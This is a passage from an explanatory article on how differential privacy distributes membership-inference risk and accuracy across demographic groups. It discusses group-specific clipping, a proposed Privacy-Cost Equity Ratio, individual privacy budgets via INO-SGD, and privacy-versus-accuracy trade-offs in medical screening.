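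Their attack sets a separate threshold for each person. It compares many models trained with and without that person's record, but tests many people at once to save time. When measured with this attack on handwritten digits, DP-SGD narrowed the gap from 4.9 to 3.5 points. It had appeared to widen the gap slightly when measured with two older attacks. If the same digits were at the extremes both with and without DP-SGD, the most exposed digit gained 1.4 points more protection than the least exposed one.

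To narrow the gap further, the researchers gave each group its own clipping bound:

group's bound = usual bound × min(τ, size of batch's average gradient / size of group's average gradient).

τ caps the increase, and the method adds noise to the averages to keep them private. Suppose the usual bound is 1, τ is 2 and the batch's average gradient has size 0.3. A group with an average of 0.6 gets a bound of 0.5, and a group with an average of 0.1 gets the maximum of 2. As with Xu, Du and Wu's separate bounds, the noise is scaled to the highest bound, so it hides members of the group with the 0.5 bound especially well.

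The table shows results at ε = 10, in the order ordinary training, DP-SGD and group-specific clipping.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.9 / 94.5 / 92.6 | 4.92 / 3.54 / 2.92 |
| Adult | 85.0 / 84.9 / 84.9 | 0.42 / 0.27 / 0.16 |
| Law school | 89.8 / 89.7 / 89.6 | 0.90 / 0.59 / 0.43 |
| UTKFace photographs | 85.9 / 86.8 / 84.6 | 1.75 / 1.19 / 0.74 |

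In over 90% of cases, the method did not increase the risk for better-protected groups. But the gaps on Adult and the law data were already below 1 point, so the practical benefit there is small.

This remedy for unequal privacy also conflicts with one for unequal accuracy. Xu, Du and Wu's method gives more influence to groups with many large gradients, while Yang, Huang and colleagues' method gives those groups less, because large gradients make their records easier to detect. A developer who uses clipping to help a struggling group therefore has to choose between improving its accuracy and protecting its privacy. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that their method does not worsen unfair outcomes, but it does not remove the unfairness left by DP-SGD.

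### Comparing benefits with exposure

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, argues that a group that involuntarily bears more privacy risk should receive proportionally more benefit. The proposed measure, the Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio, is

PCER = share of positive predictions / max(overfitting gap, 0.001).

The overfitting gap is the model's accuracy on a group's training records minus its accuracy on new people from that group. It is a proxy for membership risk because a model that memorises its training records is usually more accurate on them than on new ones. An auditor can calculate the gap from a few published figures without simulating an attack.

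One test used a model that predicts from online biographies whether someone is a professor or a nurse. It predicted "professor" for about 86% of men and 33% of women. The table is based on the average overfitting gaps and the assumption that privacy does not change these rates.

| Training | Overfitting gap, men / women (points) | PCER, men / women | Difference | Men's PCER divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
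| No privacy | 2.92 / 4.46 | 29 / 7 | 22 | 4.0 |
| ε = 1 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 169 / 51 | 118 | 3.3 |

Without privacy, women had more exposure and fewer "professor" predictions. Private training cut the overfitting gap by more than 80% for both sexes, but the difference between their PCERs became five times as large. The ratio of the two PCERs, however, suggests a slight improvement. Naidu judges fairness by the difference, which tends to grow as privacy improves because the denominators shrink. By this measure, training without privacy looks the most equitable on this dataset and on the Adult dataset grouped by race. Naidu warns against comparing the size of the difference across datasets and suggests dividing it by the average PCER in future work.

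PCER has another problem when a positive prediction is harmful, as in Compas, where it means predicted re-arrest. In that case, Naidu interprets PCER as a ratio of harm to privacy exposure. But if a group's exposure doubles while its rate of harmful predictions stays the same, its ratio halves, which makes the group appear better off. Counting low-risk predictions as the benefit would avoid this. The Compas results also give little support to the claim that African-American defendants are more exposed under differential privacy. At ε = 5, the average overfitting gap was 0.65 points both for them and for other defendants.

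Equal accuracy on training records and new records doesn't guarantee privacy, either. A model could be right about everyone but 99% confident about people in the training data and only 70% confident about others. The overfitting gap would be zero, but an attacker could still use the difference in confidence to identify every member of the training data. At very small ε, the gap usually falls below the floor of 0.001, so differences in PCER become differences in positive predictions multiplied by 1,000.

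Naidu presents compensation as one moral view among several. Someone who cares about equal treatment would compare only the predictions, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls might try to help the worst-off group. Naidu prefers compensation partly because DP-SGD cannot equalise memorisation between groups. Group-specific clipping weakens that argument because it reduces the inequality directly.

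### When people choose their own privacy

An organisation could let each person choose their own ε instead of setting one for everyone. Existing methods give some people stronger privacy by using their records less often or by clipping their gradients more. Both reduce those people's influence on the model.

Suppose a hospital has 100 records of a stigmatised disease and 100 of a common one. The patients with the stigmatised disease ask for one-quarter of the usual privacy loss per step. Privacy loss grows with the square of the clipping bound, so the hospital halves the bound for their records. If every gradient reaches its bound, the common disease has twice as much influence on training as the stigmatised one, even though the data are balanced.

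In *INO-SGD*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that this can make a model less accurate for people similar to those who asked for stronger privacy. Early in training, predictions for these people may get worse while predictions for others improve. An ordinary model can recover with more training, but a private one may use up its privacy budget before it recovers.

The hospital can't simply give the stigmatised disease more weight, because that would break its privacy guarantee to those patients. INO-SGD instead ranks the examples in each batch by loss and reduces the weight of those the model already predicts well. It also limits the total change any one record can cause, including changes to other records' weights, so each person's chosen guarantee still holds.

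In tests on image data, INO-SGD raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points for the classes with the strongest privacy. Overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, but accuracy fell moderately for some classes with weaker privacy. In the main experiments, each data owner had different classes of image, so all images in a class had the same privacy level. The imbalance would probably be smaller if some patients with the stigmatised disease accepted weaker privacy.

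### When is lower accuracy a fair price?

Privacy risks fall on the people in the training data, while wrong predictions may harm other people later. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50 patients with a rare disease, then uses it to screen 1,000 later patients who have the disease. Suppose also that differential privacy reduces an attacker's accuracy at guessing whether someone was in the training data from 70% to 52%, where chance is 50%, and reduces the share of cases the model detects from 80% to 70%. The attacker would make about 9 fewer correct guesses about the 50 patients, and the hospital would miss 100 more cases.

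Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each mistake. If everyone in the dataset has the disease, membership reveals a person's diagnosis and might lead to them losing a job, but membership reveals almost nothing if the dataset covers the whole population. A missed case also matters more when early treatment works.

The hospital should first look for protection that reduces accuracy less than differential privacy does. In Askari and Golnari's X-ray study, an attack on one neural network distinguished training patients from others with an AUC of 0.907. With a simpler linear model, the attack's AUC fell to 0.694, and diagnosis was slightly better. Unlike differential privacy, a simpler model offers no formal guarantee, and 0.694 is still well above guessing. But if the hospital judged differential privacy only against the neural network, it would overstate how much protection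 requires adding noise, because switching to the linear model provides some of that protection without it.

Developers usually make this decision when they choose ε. Naidu argues that affected communities should help define what counts as a benefit and what compensation is proportional. According to Naidu, neither NIST's guidance on differential privacy nor the bias-monitoring rules in the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses how the burdens of privacy fall on different groups.

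Consulting a community doesn't settle whose interests count. Current patients may want strong privacy, while future patients with the same disease may prefer a more accurate model. Individual privacy budgets let the people whose records are at risk choose their level of protection, but much of the resulting loss in accuracy falls on later patients. Compensating a group with extra favourable predictions helps future applicants but not someone whose record has already leaked. An agreement based on a group's average risk could also fail individual members, such as the person in Chang and Shokri's data whose risk reached 93%.
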